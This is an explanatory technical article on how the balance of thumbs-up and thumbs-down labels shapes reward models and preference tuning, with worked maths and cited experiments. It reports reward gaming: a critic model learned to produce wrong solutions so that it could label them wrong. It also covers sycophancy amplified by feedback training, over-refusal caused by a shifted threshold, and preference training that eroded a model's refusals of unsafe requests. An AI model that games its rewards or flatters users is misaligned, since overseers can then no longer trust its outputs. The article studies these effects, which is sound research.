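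Some methods apply a milder correction than weighting by raw counts. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes the class-balanced loss, which replaces the number of examples in a class, $n$, with an "effective number", $(1-c^n)/(1-c)$, on the assumption that later examples partly repeat earlier ones. The developer chooses the constant $c$, between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.99$, 900 approvals count as 100 and 100 disapprovals as 63, so each disapproval gets 1.6 times the weight of an approval, instead of the 9 times that raw counts would give. With $c = 0.999$, it gets 6.2 times the weight.

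Focal loss makes the weight depend on how difficult an example is. If $g_t$ is the probability that the model gives to an example's actual label, the loss is

$$-\alpha_t\,(1-g_t)^{\gamma}\log g_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is an optional class weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 and $\alpha_t$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the model already gets right with 90% confidence keeps 1% of its usual loss, while one to which it gives only a 10% chance keeps 81%. Researchers developed the method for finding objects in images, where patches of background vastly outnumber objects and most are easy to recognise. In a feedback log most approvals may be similarly easy, so focal loss would shift attention to the rest. A mistaken thumbs-down on a good answer is hard to predict too, however, and would also gain influence.

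*Dr.LLM* (2025) compares these losses on very unequal classes. The researchers trained small networks to decide whether a language model should execute, skip or repeat each of its layers, using 120,956 examples of "execute", 4,399 of "skip" and 1,457 of "repeat". With the ordinary loss, the networks mostly predicted "execute". Class weights helped with "skip" but not with "repeat", which the networks learned only with focal loss.

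Logit adjustment applies the intercept shift directly. During training, the developer adds the log odds of the class shares to the model's score before computing the loss. For the chatbot this is $\log 9$, or 2.2. This constant accounts for approvals being common, so the model's own score only has to reflect whether an answer is better or worse than usual. An answer with a 90% chance of approval scores 0. The developer can instead train normally and subtract 2.2 at the end. For two classes and a model with a free intercept, both versions have the same ideal solution, but their results can differ when data or training time is limited.

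### Class weights in long training

Class weights can lose their effect if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

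The weights lose their effect because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. Until then, it has to trade mistakes on cats against mistakes on dogs, and the weights determine how much each mistake counts. Afterwards, it can lower the loss on all the examples at once by making its scores more extreme. For linear models trained on perfectly separable classes, theorists had already proved that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Removing examples can change which ones are nearest, while reweighting them can't. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, undersampling one animal had a lasting effect that compensating weights failed to undo.

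Later work supports and qualifies the finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats some of the experiments with consistent results. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), theory indicates that weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps. Byrd and Lipton themselves found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect. The amount depended on the penalty's strength, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

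Preference tuning usually stops long before the effect of class weights would fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, compared with the usual three or four epochs of fine-tuning. Training can be similarly short for reward models. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used one epoch for reward models that give a score immediately and three for those that write out their reasoning first. Class weights should therefore affect most reward models, and the size of the effect will depend partly on when the developer stops training.

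### Calibration after rebalancing

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that users approve of 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8. Rebalancing destroys this property. For the chatbot, weights that balance 900 approvals against 100 disapprovals divide the odds of approval by nine:

| True chance of approval | Estimate after balancing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
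| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

The developer can correct this by multiplying the odds by nine. Elkan proved a general formula for converting a probability that is right for one base rate into one that is right for another. It assumes that the model fitted the rebalanced data well and that only the class shares differ between the two populations.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in reward models that judge whether a coding agent has solved a software problem. The labels came from running tests, not from people. The researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts, and tested the reward models on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. AUC is the probability that a reward model scores a random success above a random failure. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the actual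 success rate.

| Successes : failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Problems solved by the top-scored of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

When the share of successes in the training data fell from two thirds to one ninth, the reward models still ranked attempts almost as well as before. But their calibration error more than quadrupled, rising from 0.121 to 0.541 on attempts by a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max. An intercept shift would produce roughly this pattern, but it isn't the whole explanation. Flash solves about 52% of the problems unaided, so a mismatch in base rates alone would have made the 1:1 model the best calibrated.

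Calibration may matter for reinforcement learning even when a reward model seems to rank responses well. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts. Training was stable against the first but became unstable and collapsed against the second. The second model had about three times the calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 lower, so either weakness could have caused the collapse.

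### Ranking and absolute scores in reward models

An intercept shift changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to one prompt. Wang, Zeng and colleagues make this argument for their own reward, the log odds that a reward model outputs "Yes" when prompted to judge whether a response satisfies a principle such as clarity. A moderate excess of "Yes" labels in training raises all the rewards by about the same amount. GRPO, the training algorithm they use, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes the shift.

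Balancing the classes changes the gap between two answers' probabilities but not the gap between their log odds. If two answers have true approval chances of 90% and 99%, their log odds differ by 2.4 both before and after balancing, while the gap between their probabilities grows from 9 points to 42. If a developer uses the probability as the reward, balancing keeps the order of the answers but changes how strongly training favours the better one.

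Having few examples of a failure does more damage than the shift in the intercept. Suppose the chatbot's 100 thumbs-down include 40 for wrong facts, 30 for code that doesn't run and only 3 for invented citations. A weight of 9 makes those three examples count as 27, but the reward model still has only three cases from which to learn what an invented citation looks like. If all three are in answers about law, it may learn to give legal answers low scores instead. Such errors change the slopes, so correcting the intercept or cutoff won't fix them, and only more examples of the failure will.

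Imbalance can accompany poor ranking. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) reports that language models trained on imbalanced data tables usually reached very high accuracy but a fairly low AUC. In one task, predicting users' clicks, only 3.9% of training examples were positive, so always predicting "no click" would be 96% accurate. The researchers switched to focal loss to avoid this.

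Absolute scores matter when a system can decline to answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier that writes 16 separate critiques of each solution to a maths problem. A solution's score is the fraction of critiques that judge it correct. The system picks an answer by weighted vote and abstains if the average score of the solutions that reached it is below a threshold. An intercept shift would change how often such a system abstains, even if it left the ranking of solutions intact. If the chatbot used its balanced reward model with a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold answers that 80% of users would have liked. Judging how far this explains refusals by real chatbots requires evidence on over-caution.

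### Experiments with balanced data

The clearest failures from imbalance come from verifiers and critics trained by reinforcement learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues had more incorrect than correct solutions in their training data, and their verifier tended to drift into answering "False" every time. They fixed this by sampling equal numbers of each. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) describes balancing the classes in the same way for a verifier of scientific answers, so that the model would reason instead of relying on the proportion of each class.

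A short calculation shows why balance helps. Let $v$ be the probability that the verifier calls a solution correct. If it earns 1 for each right verdict, then one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question bring it an expected total of

$$v_{\text{correct}} + (1 - v_{\text{incorrect}})$$

With one correct and one incorrect solution, raising or lowering $v$, the verifier's probability of answering "True", by the same amount on both leaves the total reward unchanged, so the verifier can increase its reward only by telling the two apart. With one correct and three incorrect solutions, lowering every $v$ by 0.1 loses 0.1 of reward on the correct solution and gains 0.3 in total on the incorrect ones. The verifier can then increase its reward by answering "False" more often, even if it learns nothing about mathematics. *CoVerRL* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that balanced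 training of a verifier amounts to an implicit form of preference optimisation.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested two remedies on their critic. The first divided the reward for recognising a correct solution by the share of solutions that were correct, and the reward for recognising an incorrect one by the share that were incorrect. The second kept one correct and one incorrect solution per question and dropped questions whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

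| Training data | Accuracy as a critic | Accuracy at solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, mostly wrong | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random solutions, reweighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| One right and one wrong per question | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The test set for critics contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a better-placed cutoff would have raised their accuracy even without better judgement. A better cutoff can't explain why the same model also improved at solving problems, since that task involved no judging. But the matched data also changed which questions the critic saw and how many critiques it wrote, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

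Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that balancing their labels, which were 64.6% "Yes" and 35.4% "No", did not help. For each principle, they randomly discarded examples of the more common label until the two were equal. The reward model's score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and stayed at 76.3 on JudgeBench, another such test. Balancing must have removed at least 29% of the data, and more if individual principles were more lopsided than the total, so the drop may be due to the lost examples rather than the new ratio. The original imbalance was also less than two to one, which left little to correct. Shum and colleagues, who kept the amount of data constant, got slightly better results at 2:1 than at 1:1.

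In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) used DPO, KTO and ORPO (another method that learns from preferred and rejected responses) to train language models to sort clinical-style interviews into four classes by signs of anxiety and depression. The study scored the models by macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. Rebalancing raised ORPO's best score from 0.32 to 0.38 and DPO's from 0.25 to 0.35, while KTO's stayed at 0.12.

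This doesn't show that KTO is unaffected by the ratio of approvals to disapprovals. Arcan describes the intervention as changing the class balance in a diagnostic task, which is different from changing how many responses are labeled as approved. KTO's scores also match those of a model that always gives the same diagnosis, one that is correct for about 32% of the test cases. Such a model had failed at the task before rebalancing could help it. Experiments that vary KTO's own class weights are better evidence.

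When a model generates its own training examples, it can also change the ratio of correct to incorrect ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its critiques while it continued to generate the solutions being critiqued. The model learned to produce wrong solutions, which is easy, and to correctly label them all wrong. Training on a fixed, balanced set of solutions prevented this.

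## How the label ratio changes a training update

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on approvals and disapprovals. The simplest method raises the log-probability of every approved response and lowers that of every disapproved one. The label ratio's effect on this update is easiest to see in a model that has only one thing to learn.

### A policy with one adjustable trait

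Suppose that training can change only how often the chatbot flatters its users. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't, and write the policy as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta f(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. Raising $\theta$ by 1 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 2.7.

If $f_{\text{mod}}$ is the share of the model's current answers that flatter, the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to $\theta$ is $f(y) - f_{\text{mod}}$. For a model that flatters 20% of the time, approving one flattering answer pushes $\theta$ up by 0.8, and approving one plain answer pushes it down by 0.2. Disapproving either answer pushes $\theta$ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

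Let $f_D$ and $f_U$ be the shares of approved and disapproved examples that flatter. With the class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, the total push on $\theta$ is

$$\lambda_D n_D (f_D - f_{\text{mod}}) - \lambda_U n_U (f_U - f_{\text{mod}})$$

Now let $N$ be the number of labelled examples, $p$ the approval share, $f_{\text{lab}}$ the share of all labelled examples that flatter, and $d = f_D - f_U$. Then $f_D = f_{\text{lab}} + (1-p)d$ and $f_U = f_{\text{lab}} - pd$. Substituting these gives

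$$\underbrace{N p(1-p)(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)\, d}_{\text{preference term}} \;+\; \underbrace{N\big(\lambda_D\, p - \lambda_U (1-p)\big)(f_{\text{lab}} - f_{\text{mod}})}_{\text{imitation term}}$$

The preference term depends on whether raters favour flattery, but the imitation term moves the model toward or away from the labelled answers either way.

### The preference term

The preference term has the same sign as $d$, so the label ratio can change the term's size but not its direction. In the earlier example of 1,000 rated answers, half of which agreed with the user, the agreeing answers received 490 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and the others received 410 and 90. If agreement is the trait, $d$ is $490/900 - 10/100$, or 0.44, and with equal weights of 1 the preference term is +80. In the version where approval did not depend on agreement, the preference term is zero.

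Stricter raters can leave the preference term unchanged. The quantity $p(1-p)d$ is the covariance between the trait and approval, which also equals $f_{\text{lab}}(1-f_{\text{lab}})$ times the gap between the two groups' approval rates. In the example, those rates are 98% and 82%. If stricter raters approved of 58% and 42% instead, the approval share would fall from 90% to 50%, but the gap would stay at 16 points and the term at +80.

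Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a similar result for training against a reward model. When the penalty for drift, $\beta$, is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point, the frequency of a trait changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(y),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's own responses. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change is positive if responses with the trait earn a higher average reward than those without it. Under stronger optimisation the averages no longer settle the matter, since a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase flattery even if flattering answers score lower on average.

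DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair equal and opposite weight, so the imitation term cancels and only the preference term remains. This fits the result of Blank and colleagues, whose model gave in to users more or less often depending on which of two other models had written the chosen responses.

### The imitation term

To isolate the imitation term, suppose that raters are indifferent to flattery ($d = 0$). They label 1,000 answers, of which 30% flatter, while the model being trained flatters only 20% of the time. This could happen if an older or different model wrote the answers. If the raters approve 900 answers, 270 of those flatter and 630 don't, which gives a push of $270 \times 0.8 - 630 \times 0.2 = 90$ toward flattery. The 100 disapproved answers, 30 of them flattering, subtract 10. The total is +80, so the update increases flattery even though no rater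 preferred it.

The table gives the push for other ratios, and for a model that already flatters more than the labelled answers do.

| Approved : disapproved | $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ | Push if the model flatters 20% of the time | Push if it flatters 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 : 100 | 1, 1 | +80 | −80 |
| 500 : 500 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 : 100 | 1, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 : 900 | 1, 1 | −80 | +80 |

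Mostly approving feedback makes the model more like the labelled answers, and mostly disapproving feedback makes it less like them. Neither inherently promotes flattery. If the labelled answers flatter less than the model does, approvals reduce flattery and disapprovals can increase it. For any trait, the imitation term is zero when the weighted counts of approvals and disapprovals are equal, or when the model already shows the trait as often as the labelled answers do.

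With a learning rate of 0.001, a push of 80 would raise $\theta$ by 0.08 and the rate of flattery from 20% to about 21.3%.

The effect of many steps on the same data depends on which label dominates. With 900 approvals, 100 disapprovals and equal weights, the push shrinks as the model approaches the labelled answers and stops when the model flatters 30% of the time. With 100 approvals and 900 disapprovals, the push grows as the model moves away from the labelled answers, because the penalty on disapproved examples has no bound. The push is −160 when flattery has fallen to 10% and approaches −240 as flattery disappears.

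When raters do favour the trait, imitation limits how far the model moves towards it. In the example with 490 and 410 thumbs-up, the model would end up agreeing with 60% of users, somewhat above the 50% in the labelled answers. Raising $\lambda_U$ to 9 removes the imitation term and leaves a constant push of +400, which would continue until the model agreed with everyone. Balancing the weights therefore removes an unwanted influence when raters are indifferent, but it also removes this limit when they have a preference. A penalty for drift from the reference model can limit the change instead.

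This calculation is only an illustration, because a real language model has billions of parameters, and training that changes flattery also changes length, tone and accuracy. The calculation also gives every example a fixed weight, whereas KTO and the loss function from Jung and colleagues change an example's influence as its implicit reward changes. It also assumes the model would flatter equally often on the approved and disapproved prompts. If thumbs-up come mostly from writing prompts and thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts, $f_{\text{mod}}$ takes a different value for each, and the two-term formula no longer holds exactly.

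### The baseline as a class weight

The same imitation effect appears in REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm that many current methods build on. REINFORCE changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to the response's reward, usually after subtracting a baseline from the reward. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce noise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) showed that it also determines how much the model imitates off-policy data.

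Let an approved response have a reward of +1 and a disapproved one a reward of −1. Write $\mu$ for the distribution from which the responses came, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for its approved and disapproved parts. With a baseline $c$, off-policy REINFORCE minimises

$$p\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+ \| \pi) - (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^- \| \pi) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \| \pi)$$

plus a constant. (For rewards of other sizes, the general formula weights the responses by the size of their reward.) The first divergence draws the policy toward the approved responses, and the next drives it away from the disapproved ones. The last one concerns all the responses together. If $c$ is negative, the policy moves toward the sampling distribution, and if $c$ is positive, it moves away.

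Subtracting $c$ leaves an approved response with a weight of $1-c$ and a disapproved one with a weight of $1+c$. Choosing a baseline is therefore the same as choosing $\lambda_D = 1-c$ and $\lambda_U = 1+c$. Le Roux and colleagues summarise the result as the effective proportion of positive examples:

$$\tilde p = \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_D n_D + \lambda_U n_U}$$

The approved examples' share of the total weight is $\tilde p$, so the weighted ratio of approved to disapproved examples is $\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)$. When $c = 0$, $\tilde p$ equals the ordinary approval share. When $c = -1$, $\tilde p$ is 100% because the disapproved examples have no weight.

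The usual baseline is the mean reward, $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$. Subtracting it gives each approved example a weight of $2(1-p)$ and each disapproved one a weight of $2p$. Both classes then have a total weight proportional to $2p(1-p)$, so the effective proportion is always one half. For 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals, the mean is 0.8, so the approvals have a combined weight of $900 \times 0.2 = 180$ and the disapprovals $100 \times 1.8 = 180$. A ninefold weight on disapprovals balances the classes in the same way. Some preference-tuning methods centre their scores for a similar reason.

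In the one-trait model, the imitation term becomes $N(\bar R - c)(f_{\text{lab}} - f_{\text{mod}})$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward and $c$ is the baseline. A baseline below the mean adds imitation, and one above it adds repulsion. Cao, Yuan and Xie derived the general version for updates that penalize drift in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026). Setting the baseline $\delta$ below the mean gives the mean-centred update plus $\delta$ times the update for supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses.

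They interpret the added imitation as caution about responses that the data barely cover, whose reward a model can easily overestimate. With imitation, their performance guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the result is compared against, rather than every policy the model could become. The shift in their proof shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts, so a large dataset needs only a little imitation.

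### Why the baseline drops out on-policy

If the responses come from the current policy, the baseline has no effect on the expected update. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so any change that makes some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. In symbols,

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting $c$ from every reward subtracts $c$ times this sum, which is zero. In the one-trait model, $f_{\text{lab}}$ equals $f_{\text{mod}}$ on average, and the imitation term disappears at any ratio of approvals to disapprovals.

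In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) derive the expected update for problems that the model solves with probability $p$, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Whatever the baseline, the expected update is $p(1-p)$ times the average gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. In the one-trait model that difference is $d$, so their formula becomes the preference term.

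A finite sample still contains some chance imitation. If the model flatters 20% of the time, the share of flattering answers among 1,000 of its own will typically differ from 20% by about 1.3 percentage points. At nine approvals to one disapproval, that error produces a random push of about 10 in either direction. Subtracting the mean reward removes this push, which is the noise reduction that textbooks describe.

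The cancellation also applies only to the gradient, which common optimisers change before using. Adam, one of the most widely used, rescales the step for each parameter. Decugis and colleagues found that this rescaling moves all tokens that never appear in the sampled answers by about the same amount. These tokens become more likely if rewards minus baselines add up to less than zero, and less likely if they add up to more. With plain gradient descent, the effect would be negligible because these tokens have tiny probabilities.

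As a developer keeps training a model on the same ratings, the model changes and the ratings become more off-policy. The share of approving ratings can therefore matter more with each update.

### Experiments on the share of positive examples

Le Roux and colleagues tested the effective proportion by training Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to solve maths problems. The model generated 16 solutions for each of 7,473 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and a program scored each solution +1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. From these solutions they built two training sets of 50,000, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. They then varied the baseline so that the effective proportion of correct solutions ranged from 1% to 100%, and trained for one pass through the data.

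Both training sets gave the best test accuracy when the effective proportion was about 10–20%, and accuracy fell markedly when it rose above 50%. The two curves were closely correlated, which suggests that the weighted ratio matters more than the raw count. The raw count also had some effect, because at the same effective proportion, accuracy was slightly but consistently higher when the researchers reached that proportion by choosing the examples than when they used a baseline. The best range was also 10–20% on MATH, a set of harder high-school competition problems, though the researchers tested only the training set with 10% correct solutions there.

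The mean reward was therefore not the best baseline. It gives an effective proportion of 50%. Reaching 10–20% with the evenly split data requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8.

These runs used TOPR, a variant of REINFORCE that multiplies the penalty on a wrong solution by $\pi/\mu$ (capped at 1), the solution's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The penalty therefore shrinks as the solution becomes less likely. Correct solutions keep their full weight even if the model now gives them a low probability. Keeping that weight mattered when the effective proportion was low, because training mostly on wrong solutions tended to lower the probability of the correct ones too. TOPR recovered from this, but a version that also reduced the weight on correct solutions as they became less likely did not.

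The optimum of 10–20% may partly reflect the greater weight given to hard problems. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in 14 of 16 attempts and a hard one in 2 of 16. Training on correct solutions alone gives the easy problem seven times the weight of the hard one. With a baseline of 0.6, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.4 and each wrong one 1.6, so the easy problem's total weight is 8.8 and the hard one's is 23.2. Le Roux and colleagues found the same shift toward hard problems in their data and suggest that it explains some of the improvement.

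They also set the composition of the training set directly. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions and kept only the first correct one, then filled the rest of the set with randomly chosen wrong solutions. They call this Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. Over several rounds of training, it reached 79.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for random sampling. Because each problem contributed at most one correct solution, no more than 7,473 of the 50,000 training solutions (about 15%) could be correct, which is within the range that worked best in the other experiment. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model found too few correct solutions to discard any.

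### Baselines below the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommended the opposite, setting the baseline slightly below the mean reward so that the effective proportion of positive examples is above one half. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1 and set the baseline relative to the average reward for each problem. They sampled eight solutions per problem from a copy of the model that they updated every 250 steps.

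Training accuracy generally improved as the baseline rose toward the mean, but all seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed. Seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this lower baseline corresponds to an effective proportion of 55%.

Their theory explains the abrupt change. If a policy can set the probability of each response separately, a baseline below the mean leads to a stable mixture of many responses, with a higher average reward than the original data. With a baseline at the mean, the policy generally ends up giving a single response, which may not be the best one. The one-trait model behaves similarly. With nine approvals to one disapproval, it settled at agreeing 60% of the time, but with balanced weights it kept rising toward 100%.

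The fading penalties in TOPR probably account for much of the disagreement. Arnal and colleagues kept the full penalty on a wrong solution however unlikely it had become, so they needed extra weight on correct solutions to keep training stable. TOPR reduces the penalty as a wrong solution becomes less likely, so it can learn from a larger share of wrong solutions. The experiments also differed in how often they generated new data, and no run compared the two methods under the same conditions. Cao and colleagues add that a mean baseline can work off-policy if training also penalizes drift, because the update is then zero at the best policy. Arnal and colleagues did not use such a penalty. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also recommends limiting the size of each update, since plain REINFORCE on poor data can settle on a poor policy.

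None of these results shows what balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to aim for. In the maths experiments, a program checked every answer, and the researchers measured accuracy, not flattery or caution. Applying the 10–20% range to the chatbot's 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals would also mean giving each disapproval 36 to 81 times the weight of an approval, so 80–90% of the total weight would come from 100 clicks, some of them mistaken.

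## Why rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones have different effects

In the one-trait model, approving and disapproving of the same answer had equal and opposite effects. In a real language model the two also cancel, at least over one small training step. But the approvals and disapprovals in a feedback log usually concern different answers, and training takes many steps, so ten approvals of good answers change the model differently from ten disapprovals of bad ones.

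### A three-token example

A language model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Rewarding a token $y$ means raising $\log \pi_y$. The gradient raises the score of $y$ in proportion to $1-\pi_y$ and lowers the score of every other token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_v$. Penalising $y$ reverses all the signs.

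Suppose a user asks the chatbot for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens are possible. The table shows one large step (of size 1) that either rewards "Canberra" or penalises "Sydney".

| Token | Before | Score change, rewarding "Canberra" | After | Score change, penalising "Sydney" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 40% | +0.6 | 65% | +0.4 | 59% |
| Sydney | 50% | −0.5 | 27% | −0.5 | 30% |
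| Melbourne | 10% | −0.1 | 8% | +0.1 | 11% |

Rewarding one token lowers the score of every other token, including any that begins an equally good answer, such as "The" in "The capital is Canberra". Penalising a token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If "Canberra" is four times as likely as "Melbourne", its score rises four times as much.

The penalty helps here because the model's second choice happens to be right. If "Melbourne" had started at 40% and "Canberra" at 10%, the same penalty would have raised "Melbourne" to 59% and "Canberra" only to 11%. Rewarding "Canberra" would still have raised its probability.

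### Penalties without a limit

As a rewarded token becomes more likely, the push on its own score weakens, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%. The push on a penalised token's score strengthens as the token becomes less likely, from 0.5 at 50% to 0.99 at 1%.

The loss has the same asymmetry. A rewarded token contributes $-\log \pi_y$, which can't fall below zero, but a penalised token contributes $+\log \pi_y$, which is −0.7 at a probability of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −13.8 at one in a million. Training can therefore always lower the loss further by making the penalised token less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that such an objective doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

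On-policy training largely avoids the problem because, as Le Roux and colleagues note, the model seldom samples an answer that has become very unlikely. The average push on a penalised token over samples is $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$, which falls from 0.25 when the token's probability is 50% to about 0.01 when it is 1%. With a fixed dataset, the model is still penalised for answers it has almost stopped giving.

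In one experiment, Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own solutions to GSM8K maths problems, using plain REINFORCE instead of TOPR and no penalty for drift. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs were degenerate and did not contain the phrase "The answer is", which the researchers used to find its answer. This happened even though correct solutions outnumbered wrong ones in the training set by about two to one.

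TOPR's fading penalty is one of several remedies. Negative preference optimization, which developers use to make models forget private or harmful text, shrinks the penalty on an answer as its probability falls below its level under the reference model. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, stops penalising an answer once its probability has fallen by a set fraction. In the GSM8K experiment, the model trained with PPO didn't collapse, but it soon stopped improving because most examples had passed that limit.

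### The squeezing effect

A penalty can also lower the probability of a good answer that no one disapproved of. Suppose the chatbot is more confident, with "Sydney" at 80%, "Canberra" at 15% and "Melbourne" at 5%, and a step of the same size penalises "Melbourne". "Melbourne" falls to 1% and "Sydney" rises to 90%, while "Canberra" falls to 9%. The score of "Canberra" did rise, but that of "Sydney" rose much more, and the probabilities have to sum to one. For a small step, a rival $v$ gains probability only if

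$$\pi_v > \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_y$$

where $y$ is the penalised token. The threshold here is 61.5%, so only "Sydney" gains. If the penalised token is itself very likely, the threshold is low or negative, and most or all of its rivals gain.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired responses less likely. The effect may also help explain why models trained this way repeat simple phrases, since the probability moves to whatever output was already most likely.

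If the squeezing effect comes from penalising unlikely responses, it should weaken when the model would plausibly give the rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO. It also tests a remedy that requires fewer resources, which is to add the rejected responses to the fine-tuning data before DPO begins. Those responses are then more likely when DPO starts penalising them, and the probabilities of other responses fall more slowly.

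### Likelihood displacement

In a preference pair, the reward for the chosen response should offset some of this squeezing. If both responses were single tokens and the model could set each token's score separately, the reward would offset all of it, because the chosen token's score would rise, the rejected token's would fall, and the others would stay the same. But a real model can't set scores separately, because it computes each one by multiplying a vector for the token with a vector for the text so far.

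Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* how these shared vectors can make the chosen response less likely, an effect they call likelihood displacement. Suppose each token's vector is a single number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the text's number in the direction of the difference between them, $-1-(-2) = +1$. If the text's number increases by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both.

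DPO also lowered the probability of the preferred answer in real models. Researchers trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and tokens such as "Maybe" and "No" gained.

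Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to an equally good response, but in a larger experiment it did not. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many pairs, both responses were probably refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations in the model prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

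*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate imbalance within DPO. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%. Cutting the rejected response's probability by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the loss about five times as much as raising the chosen one's by the same amount, because the loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. AdaDPO compensates by giving the chosen response more weight. It beat DPO on a length-adjusted test of chat quality in 13 of 16 combinations of settings, though its best score was only slightly higher than DPO's (48.3% against 46.4%).

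### Training on only correct or only incorrect answers

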